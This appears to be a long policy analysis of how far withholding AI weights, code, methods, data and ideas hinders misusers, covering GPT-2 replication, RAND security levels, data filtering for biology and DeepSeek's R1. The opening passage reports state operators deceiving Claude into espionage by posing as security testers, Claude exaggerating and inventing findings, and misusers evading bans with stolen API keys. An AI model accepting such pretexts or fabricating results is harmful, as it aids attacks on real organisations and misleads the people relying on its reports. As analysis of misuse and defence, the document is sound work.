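State operators also gained access to Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators persuaded Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the humans had to check its results.

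Withholding the weights did not keep any of these people out, but it let Anthropic see what was happening. Anthropic banned the ransomware seller and the extortionist and used what it had learned to build new detectors. In the espionage case, it spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. If the spies had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer could not have traced their use or cut off their access.

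Bans usually come after some of the damage is done. A Chinese group used Claude for nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Malware that Claude wrote for a Russian-speaking developer appeared on a public virus-scanning site within two hours. In the best case in the 2025 report, Anthropic's automatic checks closed two of the four accounts that a North Korean hacking group had opened, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a request.

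Since then, misusers have hidden behind honest customers by using stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes several such cases. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only other people's keys, which mixed the activist's traffic with the owners'. An affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack further targets. Banning a stolen key hurts its owner, and the thief can switch to another. Anthropic can still see the requests and trace the pattern behind them, but it can no longer identify the thief from the account.

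All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's accounts of its own successes. Anthropic cannot report misuse it failed to notice, and it benefits commercially when its monitoring looks good. The cases are good evidence that criminals and spies use closed models and that the developer sometimes catches them, but they don't show what share it catches.

A Russian group whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking team linked to the Russian state, used Claude for espionage against more than 20 organisations in 2026, although it could have downloaded an open-weight model and worked unobserved. The likeliest explanation is that closed models were better, or easier to use, by enough to justify the risk of being observed. If so, withholding the weights forced capable actors to choose between the best tool and privacy.

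A banned user can still download a published model. The value of monitoring and bans therefore depends on how far the hosted model is ahead of the best downloadable one. Judging by GLM-5.2's results, that lead was a few months.

### What it takes to keep the weights from a thief

Keeping the weights from an actor that can steal them requires good security as well as not publishing them. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of attacking a developer, and defined five security levels to match its five levels of attacker. Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it.

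| Security level | Should stop most | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers | Industry best practice everywhere; weights only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Far fewer people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
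| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no network connection, except for copies in use; eight independent layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company that has reached only SL2 has protected its weights from hobbyists, but a disgruntled employee could still take them.

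The experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously obstruct a top state operation. RAND warned that its estimates probably understate the threat, because the most advanced attacks rarely become public. Its feasibility scores also describe only a single operation, and a state that fails once can try again.

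Weights are nonetheless easier to protect than most secrets. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a developer can keep them in a few places and watch for large transfers. An engineer can memorize an idea, which is why RAND, in its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, judged them far harder to contain.

If the weights are published, a state can download a file that it would otherwise have had to spend millions and risk exposure to steal. It can then adapt the model to its own purposes and run it on its own machines, where no company keeps records. This matters most for the many governments that have no laboratory able to train such a model. A state that stole the model would normally keep it to itself, so theft does much less to arm criminals than publication does.

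A competitor's published weights matter to a well-funded lab only if the lab is behind, because it can then build on them and spend less to catch up. Alexander adds that holders of open weights can use a frontier model but not improve on it, since improvement takes computing power and research that the weights don't contain. A lab can also use a hosted model's answers for distillation. The only misuse of Anthropic's most capable model classes in its 2026 report was a case of distillation.

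### The hardware an open-weight model needs

Large models need a lot of memory to run, which gives a developer some protection even after it publishes the weights. The memory needed is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. At one byte per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes about 405 gigabytes, which fits in a server with eight processors of 80 gigabytes each. The largest open-weight models now have about a trillion weights, which take about 1,000 gigabytes at the same precision. Running one takes about sixteen of these processors, or eight of a newer type with more memory, which leaves some room for the calculations.

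Few individuals own a machine like that, but renting one is not very expensive. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour per processor that Denain and Wu assume, sixteen processors cost $24 to $48 an hour. A month of continuous use costs about $17,000 to $35,000, a small part of the budget of a million-dollar operation. A low-skill misuser with $1,000 could rent one for about 20 to 40 hours, but might not be able to set up the software.

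Most users of open-weight models can avoid even this, because hosting companies run one copy for many customers, as Hugging Face did with BLOOM, and charge each customer for the text it produces. This removes almost all of the hardware barrier, but it also lets the host supervise its users, though in a weaker form. Z.ai can guard its own service, but its rules do not bind another company that hosts the same file, and a misuser can look for the host that asks the fewest questions. Someone who rents whole machines has more privacy, because the cloud company knows who is paying but does not normally look at what the customer's model is doing.

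When a model runs on rented hardware, the hosting company can act against it. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, so legal takedown requests work better against them than against small models. A government that wanted to limit a dangerous trillion-weight model could press a few hundred hosting and cloud companies, but it could do very little about a model that fits on a laptop. The hardware barrier also shrinks as developers distil large models into small ones.

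### Verdicts for the four kinds of actor

Withholding the weights stops low-skilled misusers from getting a private copy without safeguards, provided that no other developer has published a model nearly as good. The deepfake trade shows that many people use such copies when they are available. Withholding does not stop misuse of the hosted service, which the developer has to police. Where the harm requires laboratory skill, evidence from 2025 suggests that most novices would have failed even with the weights, but this may no longer be true for the models of late 2026.

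The capable group loses the most model quality when weights are withheld. It has the staff to adapt a model and the money to run it, but it cannot train one near the frontier, so the weights are its bottleneck. Withholding them pushes it towards a weaker open model, or a hosted one where the developer may notice what it is doing. Insiders and criminal syndicates are also among the most likely to steal weights, so a developer that relies on withholding them needs at least SL3 security.

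A well-funded lab can train its own model, so withholding the weights only makes it pay for a training run, which may take months if the lab is behind. If the lab then publishes its own weights, the low-skill misuser and the capable group can use those instead.

Withholding the weights cannot stop a state programme with a strong laboratory of its own, which needs them only to save time. It does hinder governments that depend on somebody else's model, until they steal the weights. A developer at SL4 could hope to defeat most ordinary attempts at theft, but not the few operations that a leading power makes a top priority. Even without the weights, a government can rent the model under a false name or use a stolen key until the company notices.

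## What withholding code, written methods and data stops

A developer that keeps its weights private may still publish the paper, the code or the training data. These help only people who intend to rebuild a model or alter an existing one, so a low-skill misuser benefits only if someone else does that work and gives away the resulting model.

### What a paper and its code spare the reader

Someone who reads a paper doesn't have to search for an approach that works. The paper describes the design, the type of data and the main steps, and it reports results that a copier can use to check a rebuilt version. But it also tends to leave a lot out. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can reproduce results from 100 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. To set a budget for each paper, the researchers needed to know how much computing its experiment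 took, and only 20 of the 100 papers reported this.

Code fills many of these gaps. It records every setting the researchers used, including those they didn't think worth mentioning, and their fixes for the bugs they met. Code for a large model also contains the engineering techniques that keep many processors working on one training run. Connor Leahy, a leading member of EleutherAI, the collective that tried to copy GPT-3, told Shevlane that copying GPT-2 had been a matter of plugging parts together, but that a model of GPT-3's size had to run across many machines and he could not have built one alone. His group used DeepSpeed, free software from Microsoft that does some of this work, and he still thought the job needed five to ten good engineers.

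Some know-how never gets into the code. A script records that the researchers changed a setting halfway through training, but rarely why, so someone who copies the script may not know what to try next if their run fails on different machines.

Experts can often manage without the code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite Edward Raff's attempt to reproduce 255 papers without using the original code, which succeeded for 162 of them. Some of the failures may have been due to flaws in the papers. Cottier's estimates that missing code delayed GPT-3's imitators by weeks to a couple of months also suggest that withholding code slows professionals rather than stopping them.

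Withholding only the inference code achieved little for Microsoft. Its researchers released a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations but left out the short piece of code that generates its replies, because of the risk of offensive output. Other people wrote replacements, and one of the chatbot's developers linked to them from the project's page.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI published a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the training code, the dataset and the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It then released the larger versions one at a time while other groups worked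 on copies.

| 2019 | OpenAI releases | Others |
|---|---|---|
| February | Paper and 124-million-weight model | |
| May | 355-million-weight model | A university team publishes the training code for Grover, a similar model that writes fake news |
| June | | Leahy announces a copy of the largest GPT-2 |
| August | 774-million-weight model | Two students publish a copy of the largest GPT-2; Nvidia publishes code for training a model of 8.3 billion weights |
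| September | | Salesforce publishes a 1.6-billion-weight model; the Grover team publishes its largest one |
| November | 1.5-billion-weight model | |

Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed, and he found the forbidden model enticing. He had never worked with this type of model or with Google's specialised processors, and he estimated that the copy took him about 200 hours. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was "basically 80% of what you need", and he wrote the rest, which read the data and trained the model. In his account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he complains bitterly about Google's documentation and error messages. Working training code would have spared him much of that trouble. Google, which wanted researchers to use its processors, gave him about $43,000 worth of computing for free.

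Leahy said he would publish the model unless somebody changed his mind. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, explained how propagandists might use it, but Leahy was still inclined to go ahead. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, told him that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that laboratories would need a habit of caution before they built something more dangerous. Leahy agreed at once and did not publish the model. It turned out to be much weaker than he had believed. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had trained the model on too little data.

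The two students who did publish a copy, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University, had no experience with language models either. According to *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues adapted the Grover team's training code and kept most of its settings. OpenAI's own training code was still private, but a close substitute had been public since May. They put the cost of training the model at about $50,000 in cloud computing, but they used about $500,000 worth, again free from Google, to train ten models, of which the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone patient could have done it for under $10,000. The copy was slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the next size down.

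Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's approach caused a delay of about four to seven months for a malicious actor who needed a finished model to download. The delay for well-funded labs was much shorter. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, most of which had not published the full-sized result. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that releasing a large version would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed from. An OpenAI employee said that Nvidia withheld its weights to avoid bad publicity. The Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for its colleagues, though it thought they exaggerated the danger of fake news.

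Shevlane argues that companies are better than universities at this kind of restraint because managers can block a paper, while a professor or student can usually publish what they like. The students at Brown fit his argument, but Salesforce is a company and published anyway, after discussing the ethics with a non-profit. Neither group consulted OpenAI's policy staff. A plan that depends on other people's restraint needs everyone who can copy the model to cooperate, and in 2019 that included two students who got free computing from Google through a contact at their university.

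It's hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but in November 2019 OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. A year after GPT-2's first release, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reported that OpenAI had monitored forums used by fraudsters and propagandists and found discussion of language models but no successful use of them. The analysts OpenAI consulted saw no change in the operations of state-backed groups. All this monitoring covered public or semi-public discussion, so it would have missed a competent group that kept quiet. GPT-2 is therefore only weak evidence about what withholding models prevents, though it is good evidence about how hard they are to copy.

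OpenAI concluded that withholding the largest GPT-2 model had little point. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy could no longer provide security once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions, because motivated people could replicate the rest. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Andrej Karpathy, whose free program nanochat now trains a model of GPT-2's quality in about three hours for $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. Many of the savings come from improvements that other people had contributed to public code.

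### When an AI agent can write the code

The people who copied GPT-2 could all program. If an AI agent can read a paper and write the missing code, withholding the code might not stop anyone, even people who can't program.

In April 2025, AI agents were still some way from being able to rebuild a paper's work without its code. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to rebuild 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference from scratch. Agents received each paper and some clarifications from its authors, and could search the web but not look at the original code. The researchers wrote a checklist for each paper with one of its authors, 8,316 items in total, and an AI judge marked the attempts against these checklists. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%.

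They also hired people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The model led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it barely improved after the first hour, and the humans passed it after about a day. The human score was still low, since even with a paper and clarifications from its authors, trained people could not finish the work in 48 hours.

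Later scores on this test are hard to find. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research agents, found none. LLM Stats' leaderboard, *PaperBench*, lists Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, at 63.5%, but does not state whether the model took the full test or an easier version that marks the code without running it. The difference matters because o1 scored 43.4% on the easier version and 24.4% on the full one.

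Agents have become very good at running other people's published code. According to the same survey, the best agent of 2024 scored 21% on the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, which supplies the code. A late-2025 model scored 78%, and the maintainers declared the benchmark solved. Tests that leave the code out have been much harder for agents.

Salunkhe and colleagues grouped 100 papers by what the researchers had released, and asked four agents to reproduce one main result from each. The best agent in each group succeeded on 41% of papers when the code, data and weights were all public, 27% when the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model, and 15% when the code was missing too. Missing code therefore appears to cut the success rate by almost half, but the last two groups contained different papers, with only 33 in each, so chance could account for much of the gap.

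These rates are probably too low for the best agents of late 2026, because the researchers left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. But three of the four agents they tested were open-weight models, which a misuser could run without any company watching. The results are therefore a better guide to whether someone could rebuild a dangerous method unobserved than a test of the strongest closed models would be.

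Each attempt cost about $12, and a failed one typically used less than a third of its computing allowance. Someone could pay for dozens of attempts but would then have to recognise the successful one, and the agents were poor judges of their own work. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, reported 43 successes, but the graders confirmed only ten. The agents' most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Leahy, working alone in 2019, also overestimated the quality of his copy.

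Newer models still have trouble reproducing published results outside machine learning. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from the company UniPat AI, set 93 tasks in fields such as chemistry, antenna design and robotics, where the agent must operate specialist simulation software. The ten systems tested included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest averaged 59% on the checklists but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 results, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any system. Agents often built and ran the simulation but failed to show that its output supported the paper's claim.

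Ordinary data analysis is much easier for AI agents. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data and a description of the methods from 48 social science papers, but neither the code nor the results. The original code averaged more than 5,000 lines per paper. For the three best agents, over 85% of the recalculated effects pointed in the same direction as the published ones, and over 70% fell within the published margin of error. Most of the errors came from papers that had not fully described their methods.

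A vague paper obstructs even an agent that writes excellent code, and Starace and colleagues' agents had clarifications that an adversary would not get. As agents improve, a developer that worries about copying gains less from withholding its code and relatively more from leaving details out of the paper. But this also keeps those details from the honest readers who check whether the result is true.

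People without research training can also use other people's skill in directing agents. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, released replication instructions that anyone can add to two commercial coding agents, along with twelve worked examples. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent trained for replication that uses a commercial coding agent as one of its tools. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, describes an event in August 2026 at which 1,221 participants with coding agents examined 2,226 conference papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers and verified at least one claim in about half.

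In 2019, withholding code stopped anyone who lacked undergraduate training in AI or a couple of hundred free hours. Now it slows a capable group of ordinary programmers with no machine-learning specialist, though perhaps not by much if the model is small. The group still needs someone who can tell whether its copy works. A low-skill misuser who delegates everything to an AI agent can't tell, which is the main reason to think withholding code still protects against that person.

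These tests provide little evidence about the code for training a frontier model. Salunkhe and colleagues limited each experiment to 96 hours on one high-end processor, or about $190 of computing at the price they used. The difficult part of a very large run is keeping thousands of processors working together, and an agent can't practise that without the processors.

### Data that anyone can collect again

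OpenAI never published the text it trained GPT-2 on, but withholding it made little difference. OpenAI said in its paper that the text came from web pages linked on Reddit. Gokaslan and colleagues took a public archive of Reddit posts, followed the links with more than three upvotes, extracted the English text and removed duplicates. They could not match OpenAI's filters exactly, because OpenAI had described them only briefly and did not answer their questions. When OpenAI later released a sample of its documents, they found that the two datasets had different minimum document lengths. Even so, the model they trained on their dataset predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most tests, and they then published the dataset.

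A developer that withholds a collection of public text is withholding the work of collecting and cleaning it, and one sentence about its sources gives away much of the value. Withholding works better when the raw material isn't public, such as a company's customer records or a hospital's files. Kohler and colleagues had to skip social science papers with no usable data, because skill in writing code can't replace a survey that only the original researchers conducted.

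Biological measurements are the hardest data to replace. Finding out what a change to a gene does may take a laboratory, trained staff and months of work for each batch of results. A state programme can do this, and a well-funded lab can commission it. A criminal or terrorist group with a million dollars could afford a little of it, at considerable risk of attracting attention. But once researchers publish the measurements, anyone can download them.

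### Leaving dangerous biology out of an open model

Some developers publish a model's weights but withhold certain knowledge by leaving it out of the training data. The best-known case is Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences as a language model is trained on text. Its developers, led by the Arc Institute, released the weights, code and training data in 2025. They had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model performed poorly on these viruses as a result.

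In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gap would last by training Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had excluded. The model regained some of the missing ability, but on one task that mattered for misuse it did only slightly better than chance, so it was not a reliable tool. The experiment showed that excluding data only delays anyone who has the omitted data, some skill in machine learning and a modest computing budget. A state programme certainly has these, and a capable group with the right specialist might. A low-skill misuser lacks them, and would not know what to do with a model's predictions about a virus anyway.

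The same approach held up better in ordinary language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training text for models of 6.9 billion weights. The models did badly on questions about the subject but kept their general abilities. They also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The researchers estimated that this was more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training, such as teaching a finished model to refuse.

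Prompting or a little retraining can't make a model reveal something it never learned, whereas a model that has only learned to refuse still contains the knowledge. But the filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an actor who already has the documents, or who connects the model to a search engine, avoids much of the barrier. The filtered models were more than a hundred times smaller than the largest open-weight models of 2026. A much larger model might work out what the filter removed by using the ordinary biology left in its training data, and exam-style questions would not necessarily show this.

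Filtering also fails if an unfiltered model of the same quality is public. A single group with the necessary data and skill can defeat it by retraining a filtered model and passing it on, as the deepfake makers did with image generators.

Proposals in 2026 have therefore shifted from restricting models to restricting data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort pathogen data by how much they would add to a model's dangerous abilities. Access restrictions tighten with each level. The scheme focuses particularly on newly created data, which is sensible because no restriction can retrieve data already in public archives.

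Such controls on data would most hinder capable groups, which can retrain a model but cannot run the experiments. A state programme with its own laboratories could still produce the measurements, slowly and at some expense, and a country that declined to join could keep publishing data. The controls would also burden vaccine researchers and public health laboratories, who would have to apply for data that they now download.

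### Verdicts on the three layers

The conclusions below assume that the developer withholds the layer completely and that no close substitute is public. The second assumption can fail quickly, as the GPT-2 copies show.

| Actor | Code | Written method | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill misuser | Unaffected directly; could not use it, and cannot yet check an agent's version | Unaffected directly; could not rebuild a model from it | Unaffected by a missing dataset; stopped by a gap in an open model's knowledge, until someone shares a retrained version or the missing documents |
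| Capable group | Slowed, and by less each year, for small models; for frontier models, lack of computing power stops it first | Slowed more than by missing code, because its engineers and agents both need a description to work from | Barely slowed if the data are public; stopped if they need a laboratory, unless it steals them |
| Well-funded lab | Slowed by days or weeks | Slowed while it finds the missing steps by experiment | Slowed by the cost of buying or commissioning a replacement |
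| State programme | Barely slowed if it has a strong laboratory; otherwise slowed until it recruits engineers | Slowed until it finds, recruits or steals the answer | Slowed at most; can collect, measure or steal |

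## What withholding the idea stops

A missing idea is the only omission that can hold back a well-funded laboratory or a strong state programme. With enough money, processors and engineers, a laboratory can write its own code, collect its own data and train its own weights. Money helps much less when nobody on the staff knows which approach works, because the laboratory then has to pay for experiments that may all fail.

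Withholding an idea seldom holds back rival developers for long. Their researchers read the same papers and try similar experiments, staff change employers, and a company that sells a product has to tell customers roughly what is new about it. Cottier guessed that another developer would have made GPT-3's discoveries within about six months. OpenAI kept the method behind its first reasoning model secret in 2024, but it became public after about four months.

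### Who can use an idea

In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide ideas into three kinds by when developers use them. Ideas about the main training run produce a better or cheaper base model, the general-purpose model that later stages refine. They include better ways of cleaning data and the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Post-training ideas improve a base model after that run, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the ones those people prefer. Ideas about inference, or running a finished model, make it faster or cheaper, or get better answers out of it without changing its weights.

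Someone who steals an idea still has to build a model, whereas stolen weights provide a working one at once. But the idea can improve every model its holder trains from then on, while a stolen model falls behind as newer ones appear. An outsider who had learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback before researchers described it publicly would have had nothing to run, but could have made each later model much more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some ideas are, in certain respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

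An idea is valuable only to someone with the means to use it. A technique that halves the cost of training saves $50 million for a lab planning a $100 million run, but nothing for someone who wasn't going to train a model. A group without processors might still use a stolen idea to fill one gap, but it could not reproduce the whole system.

Some ideas are cheap enough for weaker actors to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that small teams, or even individuals, can apply many post-training and inference techniques to models whose weights are already public, so someone else has already paid for the expensive training. One such technique, low-rank adaptation, trains a small correction to a model's weights instead of all of them. Another, chain-of-thought prompting, gets better answers to reasoning problems by having the model work through the steps in writing, and it needs no special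 equipment. A developer that discovers a technique like these can't assume that only rich rivals would benefit from it.

The entries below are rough judgements about who could act on each kind of idea.

| Kind of idea | Low-skill misuser | Capable group | Well-funded lab or state programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | No use for it | Could sell it, but cannot afford a run large enough to profit much | Improves every later model or makes it cheaper |
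| Post-training | Gains only if someone else applies it and shares the result | Can apply it to an open-weight model | Can apply it to its own models |
| Inference | Can use the simplest, such as a way of wording requests | Can use most of them | Can use all of them, and saves most if it serves many users |

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, trying approaches and correcting mistakes. OpenAI announced its first, o1, on 12 September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o.

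OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, left out the training algorithm, the data and the rule for deciding which reasoning to reward. OpenAI withheld the weights, as usual. It also hid o1's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the model's unaltered thoughts for signs of trouble. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their own models on o1's reasoning.

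OpenAI still disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that earns rewards more likely. It described the process as highly data-efficient. It also published o1's reasoning on several hard problems and graphs in which o1's score rose smoothly with more of this training and more time to think. A rival deciding whether to use its processors this way now knew that the approach worked and kept working at larger scale. It still had to find out what to reward and how to keep the training from going wrong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the concept of reasoning models as their example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

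In January 2025, DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and an account of how it made the model. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on five of eleven benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released a reasoning model at about the same time, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* discusses the two models together.

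The central method turned out to be simple. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started from DeepSeek's existing base model, V3, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. They rewarded correct final answers in the required format, but gave the model no examples of good reasoning and did not judge the reasoning it produced. During training, the model's score on the olympiad qualifier rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches.

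The training algorithm compares a model's attempts with one another. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, each answer earns a reward, and the algorithm calculates how much better or worse than the group each one did:

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The usual algorithm had needed a second model, about as large as the first, to predict rewards, so leaving it out saved a lot of memory and computing. DeepSeek's researchers had already described the algorithm without the second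 model in a 2024 paper.

The output of the first version, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer account by the same researchers, describes the extra stages that turned it into R1. They trained V3 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and applied reinforcement learning again. They then trained it on about 800,000 worked examples, about 600,000 of them reasoning answers that their own model had produced and automatic checks had accepted. A last round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general helpfulness. The final model scored 79.8% on the olympiad qualifier, barely more than R1-Zero, so the simple first stage had supplied nearly all of its mathematical ability.

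This training cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that it ran for 80 hours on 512 Nvidia processors. Neither figure includes earlier experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimate that DeepSeek spent well over $500 million in total on hardware. DeepSeek could act on the idea cheaply because it already had almost everything else it needed.

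By then, not knowing the idea also held back some much smaller actors. DeepSeek had released V3's weights in December 2024, so a capable group whose engineers could manage 512 processors might have repeated the last step, turning V3 into R1, for $294,000 if it had known what that step was. It had no need to, because DeepSeek released R1's weights a month later.

It isn't clear how much OpenAI's announcement helped DeepSeek and Moonshot. It may have prompted them to start work, or they may already have been well on their way. Either would explain why they finished so close together. OpenAI's silence seems to have had a greater effect on researchers outside the leading companies. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning for language models might have taken some inspiration from R1. Those researchers'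 wait ended when DeepSeek decided to publish, a decision OpenAI didn't control.

### Copying a model through its answers

A developer that withholds its weights and ideas usually still sells access to its model, and a rival can collect the model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. The rival's model gains much of the original's ability, although the rival never learns the original's weights or how the developer trained it.

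Companies routinely distil their own models. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models. One of them, a 32-billion-weight model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on every benchmark DeepSeek tried. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this within days of R1's release and told the *Financial Times* that it had proof. David Sacks, the US president's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" but gave no details, Fortune (2025) reported. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who instead credited DeepSeek with new ideas built on other people's published research.

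DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published its peer-reviewed paper. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning generated by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that they trained the base model only on web pages and e-books, and that some of these contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which they had not included on purpose. Sun found the denial as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, told *Scientific American* that he could not be completely sure it was true, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested the method was good enough without OpenAI's data.

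DeepSeek did not publish its training data, and its denial is narrower than the charge. The denial covers the base model's text and R1's reasoning examples, but it does not clearly cover the roughly 200,000 other examples that R1 was also trained on. Those examples were on subjects such as writing and factual questions, and some came from the set used to refine V3.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* made a much larger accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had gone through resellers. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming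 and using software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to spell out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Anthropic said it traced the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and other records, and linked some DeepSeek accounts to named researchers. Other companies had seen some of the same activity. Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check them, and it gains if governments restrict its Chinese competitors. But the details are specific enough for the companies to dispute, and one would be hard to explain as ordinary use. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

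Some of the public replies came from people outside the accused companies. Anthropic accused Alibaba as well in June 2026, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, before it went to press. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. That is true, as Anthropic had conceded, but it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. By September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

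The US government has since gone further than Anthropic. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six companies of distillation and describe it as the core of their strategy for developing AI. The agencies also say DeepSeek used distillation to train both V3 and R1, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. Anthropic now accuses seven companies. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, gives 151 million exchanges for Alibaba alone.

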